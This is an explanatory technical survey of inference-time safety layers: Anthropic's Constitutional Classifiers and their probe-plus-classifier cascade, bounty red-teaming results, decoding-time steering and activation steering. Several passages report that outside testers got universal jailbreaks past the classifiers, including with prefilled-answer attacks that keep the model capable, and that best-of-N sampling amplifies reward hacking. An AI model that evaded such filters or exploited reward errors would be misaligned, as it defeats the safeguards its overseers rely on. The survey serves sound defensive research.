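Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers to defend against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It was mainly concerned with universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a dangerous field, so someone could use one to get help with a whole project. The "constitution" is a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content, for example on chemical weapons, and is separate from the document Anthropic uses to train Claude's values. A language model uses the rules to generate training examples for the classifiers.

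The first version, from 2025, used one classifier for requests and another for answers. Testers found gaps because an answer can look harmless when classified without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier. It checks the request, then repeatedly checks the answer together with the request while the host is writing, and it can stop the answer partway through.

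The exchange classifier needed 50 per cent more computation than the older pair, so Cunningham and colleagues put a classifier that needs less computation in front of it. This first stage checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 10 per cent of traffic, to the larger classifier. A false alarm there only triggers a second check, so the operator can make this stage very sensitive. The two-stage design, newer models and faster software together cut computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with the exchange classifier.

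In the final version, a linear probe replaces the cheap classifier. The host computes activations anyway, so the probe only has to combine them. Let *h*ₜ be the activations from all the host's layers at token *t*, joined into one long list. The probe has learned a direction *w* and a bias *b*, and computes

*z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*ₜ))

where *p*ₜ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. For a 27-billion-weight Gemma model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this would take about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion.

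One odd token could give a very high *z*ₜ and stop a harmless answer. During training, the probe therefore uses the average of the last 16 scores:

*s*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2. Alone, the token scoring 8 would give a probability above 0.999, but the average is (8 − 30)/16 = −1.375, which gives a probability of 0.20. If all 16 tokens score 1, the average is 1 and the probability is 0.73. The smoothed probe therefore responds more to steady evidence than to a single spike. In use, the system replaces the 16-token window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

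Training was also difficult because each label describes a whole exchange. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for treating them as harmless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each position in proportion to exp(*s*ₜ). If two positions have smoothed scores of −3 and 2, the second gets 99.3 per cent of their combined weight. In a harmful exchange, the probe then learns mainly from the passages it scores highest. In a harmless one, the same weighting heavily penalises high-scoring false alarms.

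When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happened for about 5.5 per cent of traffic, an external classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the external classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 stored attack exchanges, a probe and a small classifier together let fewer attacks through than either alone, and fewer than two external classifiers together. The researchers chose the weights for each pair on the same data they used to score it, so the measured advantage is probably somewhat too large. On its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers.

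### What Anthropic's tests show

Anthropic paid people to look for universal jailbreaks in each version. The testers had eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it obtained harmful answers to more than five of them. An answer counted as harmful if it had at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

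| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Test queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Relative computation | Production traffic refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050 |

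The saving in computation is large and credible. The final system uses less than a fortieth of the computation that the exchange classifier uses, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1 per cent to the host model's computation. The first-generation classifiers added 23.7 per cent.

The fall in vulnerabilities is less certain because the counts are small. If the older pair and the exchange classifier were equally vulnerable per query, chance would produce a split at least as favourable as 13 to 2 about 25 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for the oldest and newest systems is about 15 per cent. The hosts also differed, and the bounties and questions changed between some rounds. The results for attacks that answered all eight questions in comparable detail are more impressive. Testers found four on the older pair, one on the exchange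 classifier and, in an estimated 1,736 hours of work, none on the final system.

Anthropic compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent of queries with 0.38 per cent for the 2025 system, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for this study, its rate was only 0.073 per cent. Most of the improvement over the published 2025 figure therefore came from something other than the new architecture. The exchange classifier alone refused less than the final system does. The 0.05 per cent figure counts all flags, correct or not, from a month in which the system scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without blocking anything.

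Anthropic ran all these tests itself, and other testers have since had more success in getting past the filter. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, though this took substantial effort. They also found that some attacks made the host much less capable, with Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions falling from 74 per cent to 49 or 32. This would limit the damage, but they warned that attackers could probably find methods that reduce the host's ability less. In May 2026, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported that a well-resourced attacker could evade the deployed classifier on three Claude models while the host kept nearly all its ability. Anthropic's filter makes misuse take more time and resources, and stops people who lack the skill or patience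 to evade it, but it can't be the only protection against a capable group.

### An added filter or more safety training?

Anthropic's test of its first-generation classifiers is the most direct evidence on what a filter adds to safety training. With safety training alone, 86 per cent of jailbreak attempts on Claude succeeded. Adding the classifiers reduced this to 4.4 per cent, which means they stopped about 95 per cent of the attacks that got past the training.

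The test compared training alone with training plus a filter. It doesn't show what Anthropic could have achieved by spending the same effort on further training, or how well the filter would protect a host with no safety training. Anthropic both developed the filter and ran the test, using attacks that were already good at defeating the training. The host would probably refuse undisguised harmful requests from ordinary users far more than 14 per cent of the time.

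Developers can update a filter more easily than a host, since a guardrail classifier may have only one or two billion weights. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a system that keeps such a classifier up to date at Sangfor, a Chinese security company where some of them work. Once a person confirms a new kind of failure, language models write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples based on it. The system checks the examples, selects more of those that the current classifier gets wrong, and retrains the classifier on the selection. This takes 16 to 24 hours for each new threat, including about 2 hours of human work. The manual process it replaced took 40 to 90 hours. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without further human help.

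For a new category such as help with gambling, the harmless examples are legitimate requests on the same topic, such as asking for advice on how to stop. Without them, the classifier could learn to block every mention of gambling. An operator can also use this method to add a political restriction as quickly as a defence against fraud. One of the new categories at Sangfor was "territorial-sovereignty misinformation".

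## How can a layer steer the choice of each word?

A layer can steer word choice by raising the probability of tokens that are likely to lead to a better answer. It can use a reward model, a second language model or a second prompt to judge which tokens these are. Such a layer could in theory match fine-tuning exactly, but the best fine-tuned models have usually done better in practice, partly because it is hard to judge an answer from its first few words.

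### The ideal target

Suppose the host produces an answer *y* with probability *h*(*y*), and a reward model gives that answer a reward *r*(*y*). A layer that always returned the highest-scoring answer would be risky, because reward models make mistakes, especially on unusual text. Researchers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the host. They look for the probabilities *π* that maximise

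Σ *π*(*y*) *r*(*y*) − *β* Σ *π*(*y*) log(*π*(*y*)/*h*(*y*))

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when *π* equals *h* and grows as they differ more. *β* sets the size of the penalty for this divergence.

To find the best *π*, define

*q*(*y*) = *h*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* is the sum of *h*(*y*) exp(*r*(*y*)/*β*) over all answers, so that the values of *q* add up to 1. Rearranging gives *r*(*y*) = *β* log(*q*(*y*)/*h*(*y*)) + *β* log *Z*. Putting this into the original expression cancels *h* and leaves

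*β* log *Z* − *β* Σ *π*(*y*) log(*π*(*y*)/*q*(*y*))

The first term doesn't depend on *π*. The sum in the second term is the divergence of *π* from *q*, which is never negative and is 0 only when *π* equals *q*. The best choice is therefore *q*, which is the host's probability times exp(reward/*β*), rescaled to add up to 1.

With three possible answers and *β* = 1, the calculation looks like this:

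| Answer | Host's probability | Reward | Probability × exp(reward) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The expected reward rises from 0.70 to 1.35, and the penalty is 0.32, leaving 1.03. Always choosing C would give a reward of 2 but a penalty of 1.61, leaving 0.39, which is less than the 0.70 from not intervening. A smaller *β* allows stronger steering, so at *β* = 0.5 the probability of C rises to 0.80. Hard rules like those in SEM-CTRL are the extreme case, where forbidden text has a reward of minus infinity.

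Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment-Aware Decoding* that RLHF has the same target and that the DPO method starts from the same formula. Given the same host, reward and *β*, an ideal decoder would therefore produce each answer with the same probability as an ideally fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning does the work once, before deployment, while a decoder repeats it for every answer.

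### Why it is hard to guide single tokens

The formula applies to whole answers, but the host generates one token at a time. To match the target, a layer would have to multiply each candidate token's probability by the average of exp(*r*/*β*) over every way the host might finish the answer.

Suppose the host is equally likely to start with either of two words. After the first word, every answer has a reward of 1. After the second, half the answers have a reward of 0 and half have a reward of 2. The average reward is 1 in both cases, but with *β* = 1 the average of exp(*r*) is 2.72 for the first word and 4.19 for the second. The ideal layer would therefore choose the second word 61 per cent of the time, while a layer that used only the average rewards would choose each word 50 per cent of the time. A real answer has far too many possible continuations to check. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues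 (2026) point out in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that practical methods that guide single tokens do not match the ideal probabilities.

These methods usually take the host's most probable candidates and score each one by

log *h*(token) + *w* × *r*(text so far, including the token)

where *w* plays the role of 1/*β*. ARGS, an early method of this kind, gets *r* from an ordinary reward model. But such a model has learned to score finished answers, and an unfinished answer can look bad simply because it stops in the middle of a sentence.

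Hu and colleagues tested ARGS on 100 general instructions with a small Qwen3 model. The average reward of the finished answers fell from 1.81 without a layer to −9.57 with ARGS. They then trained a value model, which estimates from a partial answer how good the finished one will be. Earlier value models had to predict the final reward at every token, but this one's predictions only need to average out to that reward, so it can rate some tokens as more helpful than others. The new model raised the average reward to 5.53. This gain may be somewhat inflated, because the reward model that supplied the training scores is from the same series as the one that judged the results.

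### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-*N* sampling, the host generates *N* complete answers, a reward model scores them, and software returns the highest-scoring one, so the reward model never has to judge a fragment. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 returns A, B and C with probabilities of 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59, fairly close to the ideal 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Raising *N* has much the same effect as lowering *β*.

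Best-of-N can only return an answer that the host generates. If 1 answer in 1,000 is good, 64 attempts will include a good one only about 6 per cent of the time. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* tested this limit with attacks in which the attacker writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue. Against Llama 3.1 8B, 54 per cent of attacks succeeded without a layer, 43 per cent with ARGS and 34 per cent with best-of-64. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 6.0 per cent without a layer to 4.0 per cent with ARGS and 0.4 per cent with best-of-64. Best-of-64 also beat ARGS on helpfulness, but it had to generate 64 answers for every one it returned.

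### When more samples make answers worse

A larger *N* also gives the reward model more chances to make a serious mistake. Suppose 1 per cent of the host's answers are bad, but the reward model scores them above all the others. Best-of-10 then returns a bad answer about 10 per cent of the time, and best-of-100 does so about 63 per cent of the time. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it also affects RLHF.

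Huang and colleagues proved that best-of-N is not the best method for maximising the expected true reward, and proposed a more complicated replacement. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reply that the true reward usually has no meaningful numerical value, since people only compare answers. They instead measure the win rate, which is the probability that the chosen answer beats an ordinary answer from the host, counting a tie as half a win.

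Let *ε* be the share of random pairs of host answers that the reward model ranks wrongly. Best-of-N can make any answer at most *N* times as probable as it was under the host, so it can magnify these errors at most about *N* times. Sriraman and Block compare its win rate with that of some better model. They prove that, up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

*N* *ε* log(1/*ε*) + *E*

where *E* measures how much the better model relies on answers that the host rarely writes. As *N* grows, *E* shrinks but the damage from reward errors can increase, so an operator has to find a value in between. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method that only samples from the host and scores the samples can do much better than a well-tuned best-of-N.

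To stop the damage from growing with *N*, they propose drawing *N* answers and returning a random one from the best-scoring fraction 1/*M*. With *M* = 10 and *N* = 100, that means a random pick from the top ten. In the example above, this returns a bad answer about 10 per cent of the time instead of 63, and the rate stays the same even with 1,000 samples. The operator must still choose *M*, and a poor choice leaves many bad answers.

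This is a good defence of best-of-N for everyday writing, where people mostly care which answer is better. It is less convincing for safety, because the win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a dangerous one as equal losses. An operator worried about rare disasters needs a measure that accounts for their severity.

### Guidance from a second model

Instead of a reward model, a layer can use a small model that has had preference training to guide a large host model that hasn't. In Nudging (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2025), the host writes normally until it becomes uncertain, meaning that its most probable token has a probability below a threshold such as 0.4. The layer then inserts the small model's preferred token, and the host continues from there.

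*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) tested Nudging with nine models on six datasets. The results ranged from large gains to large losses, even for the same pair of models. Guidance from a 1-billion-weight Gemma model raised an 8-billion-weight Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics from 11 to 59 per cent, but lowered it on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 58 to 45 per cent. When a small Qwen model guided a larger one, the results were worse on all six datasets than with no guidance.

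Pairs in which the small model supplied more than about 20 per cent of the tokens tended to do worse. Gan and colleagues suggest that a bad token raises the host's uncertainty again, which triggers more interventions. Limiting interventions to 15 per cent made results worse for all four pairs they tried, so frequent intervention seems to be a symptom of poor guidance rather than the main cause of failure. An operator could still use the intervention rate as a warning sign, since measuring it takes only a small sample of text.

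The evidence for this pattern is limited. The correlation was statistically significant on only three of the six datasets, with nine model pairs per dataset. One of the three was XSTest, a safety test on which the paper's figures are inconsistent. When Llama guided Gemma, Nudging scored 0.10 on a sample of 100 prompts but 0.90 on the full test, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

Gan and colleagues also propose replacing Nudging with BlendIn, which mixes the two models' probabilities when the host's confidence is low and gives more weight to the more confident model. If the host's top probability is 0.3 and the small model's is 0.6, the small model gets about two-thirds of the weight. The paper reports improvements of up to 50 per cent, but that figure reflects a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 on one of the 100-prompt samples. On the full tests, BlendIn gained at most 0.02 over Nudging, well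 within the margin of error. The study is therefore more useful as an outside test of Nudging than as evidence for BlendIn, although Gan and colleagues had an interest in finding faults in Nudging.

### Intervening on only some tokens

Hu and colleagues also intervene only where the host is unsure, but they keep the host's own candidates and adjust their probabilities with the value model. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

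*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

where the sum covers the probabilities *p* of all possible next tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have an entropy of 1.03, while probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.39. The best threshold was usually around 1.0, so the layer would intervene in the first case and leave the second alone.

For nearly every model, results were best when the layer adjusted between 20 and 80 per cent of tokens. Adjusting more brought no improvement and sometimes made answers worse. Choosing tokens by entropy worked better than choosing them at random. Adjusting only the first part of the answer did well on safety tests but less well on helpfulness, perhaps because a model's first few words often determine whether it refuses.

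This is consistent with the 20 per cent warning from Gan and colleagues. Nudging replaces the host's token with one from a weaker model, which can disrupt the sentence. The value model only reweights tokens to which the host already assigns high probability, so it can act more often with less harm.

Adjusting about 20 per cent of tokens usually matched best-of-8 sampling with roughly a quarter of the computation. The operator still needs a trained value model, which was as large as the host model in the main tests.

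### Contrasting two prompts

A layer can also steer a model by comparing what it would write under two different prompts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, use this to control how strongly a model follows its system prompt. At each token, the host computes its scores once with the operator's system prompt and once with a default one, such as "You are a helpful assistant". The layer then uses

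*z* = *z*(custom) + *α* [*z*(custom) − *z*(default)]

An *α* of 0 gives ordinary prompting, and higher values exaggerate the difference the custom prompt makes. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies *p*(custom) by the ratio *p*(custom)/*p*(default) raised to the power *α*. The result has the same form as the ideal target, with the logarithm of the ratio as the reward and *α* in place of 1/*β*.

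For example, a user asks a medical assistant about quantum mechanics, and its system prompt says to refuse anything off-topic:

| Next token | Default prompt | Custom prompt | With *α* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Any other | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The custom prompt makes a refusal six times as likely, but the model would still usually answer the question. Exaggerating this effect makes refusal the most likely response.

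In their own tests on five open-weight models, Dong and colleagues found that setting *α* to 1 improved accuracy in following precise instructions, such as length limits, by 1.1 to 8.5 percentage points. (The paper reports an average gain of 5.2 points, but the gains in its results table average 3.1.) With *α* = 2, four of the five models did worse than with ordinary prompting. The method also made one Qwen model less sensitive to wording. Across five versions of the same instructions, its accuracy varied by less than 4 points with *α* = 1, compared with 7 points with ordinary prompting.

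The largest effects came when the prompt asked for something unlike a helpful assistant. When a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model was told to imitate a student who struggles with mathematics, it still got 91 per cent of problems right. Setting *α* to 2 reduced this to 11 per cent, but it also lowered accuracy from 92.5 to 75.5 per cent when the prompt described a good student.

In Dong and colleagues' tests with the default prompt, as *α* rose from 0 to 2, Llama 3.1 8B went from refusing 18 per cent of plainly off-topic questions to refusing 81 per cent, but its acceptance of legitimate questions fell from 99 to 44 per cent. Its *d*′, which measures how well it distinguishes the two kinds of question regardless of how readily it refuses, fell from 1.37 to 0.71. These results don't support the paper's claim that models restricted to one subject refuse more off-topic questions while continuing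 to accept legitimate ones.

It worked much better to replace the default prompt with a description of the unwanted behaviour, an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. At an *α* of 3, Llama refused 63 per cent of plainly off-topic questions and accepted 96 per cent of legitimate ones, giving a *d*′ of 2.10. But it refused only 5 per cent of off-topic questions written to trick it. Both versions roughly double the computation for each token.

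In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) show why a small push can be enough to change a model's choice of word. They gave a Llama 2 model a text falsely stating that the official language of France is English, then asked a question that depended on it. Prompting the model to rely on the text raised the score for "English" from 12.2 to 17.1 and lowered the score for "French" from 19.3 to 17.6. "French" still scored higher, but making both changes a tenth larger would have put "English" ahead.

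Contrasting prompts can also promote nonsense. A token with a probability of one in a million under the wanted prompt and one in a billion under the unwanted one has a ratio of 1,000, even though it is very unlikely under both. PromptCD therefore considers only tokens whose probability under the wanted prompt is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

In its developers' tests, PromptCD raised the share of attacks that a Qwen model resisted from 18 to 76 per cent, compared with 12 per cent after fine-tuning a single layer of the network. The developers didn't test the positive safety prompt alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the contrast. They did compare PromptCD with other prompts in tests of whether models rely on a supplied text, and its advantage was often small. On one dataset, Llama 2 gave the answer in the text 76.0 per cent of the time with PromptCD and 74.6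 per cent with the better of two ordinary prompts.

A single steering strength may not suit every question. *SDA* (Xia and Deng, 2026) has GPT-4.1 rate the host's first draft from 0 to 100 and steers more strongly when the rating is low. SDA did much better than Aligner, the corrector that rewrites drafts, on helpfulness and honesty, and about equally well on harmlessness. But GPT-4.1, whose ratings had guided SDA and not Aligner, also judged the final answers.

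### Comparisons with RLHF and DPO

The most direct comparison comes from Chittepu and colleagues, who started every method from the same fine-tuned model and trained the reward models on the same preference data. They used two hosts with about 3 billion weights. Their own method, LARA, balances helpfulness against harm by replacing the reward with

*r* − *λ* × cost

where a separate model estimates the cost, meaning how harmful an answer is. If one answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 4, and another has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, a *λ* of 0 favours the harmful answer. A *λ* of 0.6, the value LARA chose for Llama, gives them 0.6 and 1.4 and favours the safer one. LARA finds *λ* by sampling answers to a small set of prompts and searching for the value at which the average cost meets the operator's limit.

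On 1,024 test prompts, Safe RLHF, which trains the model with separate reward and cost models, gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety. Among the methods that don't change the model's weights, best-of-N with LARA came closest. It was more helpful than SafeDPO, a safety-focused version of DPO, and nearly as harmless. The three methods that guided individual tokens were less helpful than the original model. These results are credible because the researchers' own method did worse than Safe RLHF.

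The evidence that LARA's choice of *λ* matters is weaker. Scores from specialised reward and cost models differed clearly between values of *λ*, but scores from GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, barely differed. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialised models. This is plausible, but it means the evidence for a benefit comes from only one pair of scoring models.

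Other comparisons use models that their developers had already trained for general release. In tests by Gan and colleagues, the trained versions of Llama and Gemma solved 87 and 86 per cent of the mathematics problems, while the best results with guidance were 60 and 67 per cent. Hu and colleagues report that Qwen3 models without preference training matched or beat the trained versions on most benchmarks when guidance intervened on 20 to 40 per cent of tokens. Llama 3 caught up with its trained version on safety but not on helpfulness or honesty, apparently because the model without preference training wrote less fluently. The Qwen3 result is impressive, but the comparison may favour guidance, because a value model trained on reward scores steered the answers and a similar reward model judged them, while Qwen's developers had trained for many other goals.

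Decoding can also improve a model that has already been trained with DPO. The ideal target can still give a low-reward answer a high probability if the host did. In the three-answer example with *β* = 3, A remains the most probable answer although it has the lowest reward. Berdoz and colleagues therefore compare the model's token probabilities before and after DPO, and choose the token whose probability DPO raised by the largest factor. To avoid nonsense, they consider only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability.

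On two openly released OLMo 2 models, GPT-4 Turbo rated these answers better than the DPO model's usual ones in 72 and 75 per cent of comparisons. For a Llama model with 3 billion weights, trained on one of the preference datasets, GPT-4 rated the new answers better in 76 per cent of comparisons, but human raters preferred them in only 59 per cent. Results were mixed for models trained with PPO, the reinforcement-learning method often used in RLHF.

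The method runs two models for every token, but an operator can get some of the gain from a single model by training it on the method's outputs. Berdoz and colleagues trained a model on a tenth of the preference data, used their decoder to generate better answers, and ran DPO again with those answers as the preferred examples. With ordinary decoding, the resulting model came close to one trained on all the data.

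## How can a layer steer the model's internal activations?

If a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, a layer can make the host express that concept by pushing the activations in that direction. This works well for some concepts and badly for others, and too strong a push ruins the text. The simplest method finds the direction by averaging sets of activations and subtracting one average from another. Newer methods learn the direction by training, vary the push from token to token, or generate a new vector for each request. All these methods need access to the host's activations.

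### Can a direction represent a concept?

The idea comes from word embeddings. In some early models, the difference between the embeddings of "king" and "queen" was about the same as the difference between "man" and "woman", as if one direction represented gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that such patterns depend on the test. GloVe, an early set of word embeddings, solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one test and fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one.

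Some features that networks use don't correspond to a direction, so the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, which says that all of them do, is false. For instance, some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, so a straight line from Monday through Tuesday leaves the circle and misses Wednesday.

There is plenty of evidence for the weak version, that some features correspond to directions. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political leaning and many other features. But as Lee and colleagues point out, finding a direction for one concept in one model is little evidence that another concept or another model has one. For example, in two models, researchers found a direction linking countries to their capitals, which often appear together in text, but none linking companies to their chief executives.

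A failed search may also mean the researchers looked for the wrong concept. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes identified whether a disc was black or white with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. When the probes instead classified discs as "mine" or "yours", accuracy rose to 99 per cent.

Interventions are better evidence for steering than probes are. In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. When they increased the feature's activation, the model's answers focused on the bridge.

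A model seems to need far more concepts than it has numbers in its activations. With 4,096 numbers, only 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another. Many more fit if they can overlap slightly, and *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) finds that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the model must also read them linearly. Because of this overlap, steering along one direction also moves the activations slightly along others.

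### Averaging and subtracting

The basic method runs the host on texts with and without a trait, records the activations at one stage of the network, and subtracts the averages:

*v* = average of *h* with the trait − average of *h* without it

During use, the layer replaces the activations *h* at that stage with

*h* + *α* *v*

where *α* is the steering strength. This usually happens at every token.

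The refund example shows how this works in two dimensions. Suppose a developer wants the support model to ask for clarification more often. Two texts in which it does so give activations of (0.1, 1.6) and (−0.3, 1.4), which average (−0.1, 1.5). Two texts in which it doesn't give (1.0, 0.4) and (1.2, 0.6), which average (1.1, 0.5). Subtracting gives *v* = (−1.2, 1.0), the vector used in the earlier example. Adding it to the original activations at different strengths changes the probabilities as follows:

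| *α* | Activations | Look up the order | Escalate | Ask for clarification | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1.0, 0.5) | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 0.5 | (0.4, 1.0) | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.260 | 0.053 |
| 1 | (−0.2, 1.5) | 0.295 | 0.188 | 0.398 | 0.120 |
| 2 | (−1.4, 2.5) | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.513 | 0.344 |
| 3 | (−2.6, 3.5) | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.390 | 0.582 |

Increasing the vector's strength at first makes the model ask for clarification more often. At a strength of 3, however, the model will probably deny the refund, because the vector also raises the score for denial, and at high strength this unintended effect outweighs the intended one.

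In a real model, steering too strongly also tends to make the output repetitive or incoherent. At *α* = 3, the added vector is more than four times as long as the original activations. Networks usually rescale activations before each stage, so adding a very long vector shrinks the original activations, which carry the information about grammar, topic and position that later stages need. The activations at different tokens also become more alike, because the same vector makes up most of each. The later stages were not trained on such inputs.

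Even at a sensible strength, a vector can work on one question and fail on the next. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs of this unreliability in the training examples, using 36 sets of two-choice questions and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. One sign is how closely the difference for each pair of examples matches the direction of *v*. If the texts in the refund example form two pairs, their differences are (−0.9, 1.2) and (−1.5, 0.8), and their cosine similarities with *v* are 0.97 and 0.98, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose differences were close to *v* in direction, and for those where *v* clearly separated the positive examples from the negative ones.

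A developer can make these checks before steering anything. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line is a poor approximation of how the model represents the behaviour. The correlations fit this explanation but don't prove it. He also found that seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a behaviour may have no single correct direction.

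### Features from sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without labelled examples, whereas averaging requires examples of a concept chosen in advance. It is a small network that converts the host's activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one token, and then reconstructs the activations from that list. Each feature has two learned directions: an encoder direction, used to measure how strongly the feature is present, and a decoder direction, which is what the feature contributes to the reconstruction. To steer, the layer multiplies a feature's decoder direction by a strength and adds the result to the activations.

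A trained autoencoder supplies thousands of directions, but finding the right one is difficult. A language model usually labels the features from texts that activate them, and AxBench notes that these labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. The autoencoder may also lack a feature for the concept an operator wants.

Wu and colleagues tried choosing the feature that best distinguished examples with a concept from those without it. These features detected concepts far better than the ones chosen by label but steered slightly worse, so a feature can respond to a concept without being good at producing it. The choice of feature still matters a lot, as Jørgensen and Hansen's better results showed.

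### Learning the direction by training

Unlike averaging, which computes the vector without checking how it changes the host's answers, gradient training repeatedly adjusts the vector to make the steered host more likely to produce the desired text.

AxBench introduced ReFT-r1, which trains one direction *w* both to detect a concept and to produce it. Each token's detection score is *h* · *w*, or 0 if that is negative. During training, the layer averages the *k* highest scores and adds *w* times this average to every token. If the scores are 0, 0.2, 1 and 3 and *k* is 2, it adds 2*w*. Training adjusts *w* to make the example answers more probable and penalises scores outside the top *k*, so that only a few tokens count as signs of the concept. After training, the layer works like the basic method, and the operator chooses the strength.

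Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, replace this objective with preference training. Their method, RePS, uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. With the vector added, it tries to increase

*D* = (*β*/*n*₁) log *p*(answer with concept) − (1/*n*₂) log *p*(answer without concept)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the answers in tokens. The weight *β* is at least 1 and is larger when the unsteered host finds the answer with the concept unlikely. DPO would keep the model close to its original behaviour, but that works against steering. A model would almost never mention the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming, so a vector that stayed close to normal behaviour could hardly make it do so.

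RePS also trains the same vector for suppression. In this part of the training, the layer removes whatever the activations contain along *w*, provided that *h* · *w* is positive:

*h* − (*h* · *w* / |*w*|²) *w*

Removing the component along *w* = (−1.2, 1.0) changes activations of (−0.2, 1.5) to (0.66, 0.79). The training then rewards the answer without the concept.

### Imitating a prompt

The methods described so far steer every token with equal strength, but *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reports that an instruction in the prompt changes activations strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others. The experiments measured this by running models on the same answer with and without the instruction and subtracting the activations.

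Their method, PSR (prompt steering replacement), therefore adds a gate:

*h* + *α* max(0, *h* · *w* + *b*) *z*

Here *z* is the steering direction, and *w* and *b* are learned values that set the strength for each token. If *h* · *w* + *b* is 1.5 at one token and −0.8 at another, the layer adds 1.5*α**z* to the first token's activation and nothing to the second's. The most direct form of training makes the steered activations match those that the instruction produced. Heyman and Vandeputte can leave answers where the instruction failed out of training, so PSR could in principle outperform the prompts it imitates.

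The gate made a large difference for steering at a single stage. On a test of format instructions, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights followed 13.4 per cent of the instructions with a constant vector and 66.1 per cent with a gated one. Both vectors used the same training objective and a fixed *α* of 1. For steering towards personality traits at every stage, a constant vector did almost as well as a gated one, perhaps because the later stages moved its effect to the right tokens.

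PSR can also imitate prompts closely. In a test on sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement), the version that acts at every stage was applied to a small Llama model. From about the tenth stage onwards, it brought the model's activations closer to those from the original prompt than a reworded prompt with the same aim did. But a single direction can't represent a detail such as the number in "include two sections", and for several kinds of format instruction the imitation barely improved during training.

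*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why such imitation is possible but limited. For any given activations, adding one suitable vector to a block of existing tokens can exactly reproduce a prompt's effect on the output of attention, the step in which a model mixes in information from earlier tokens. The vector depends on those activations, though, so the match can fail when they change. Longer prompts can add more constraints, which makes the match harder to preserve.

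### Generating a vector from a description

Training a new vector for every concept takes data and time. In *HyperSteer*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to generate vectors for the host model from descriptions such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". They trained it on about 16,000 descriptions, with 72 user requests for each, and it also worked on descriptions that were not in its training data.

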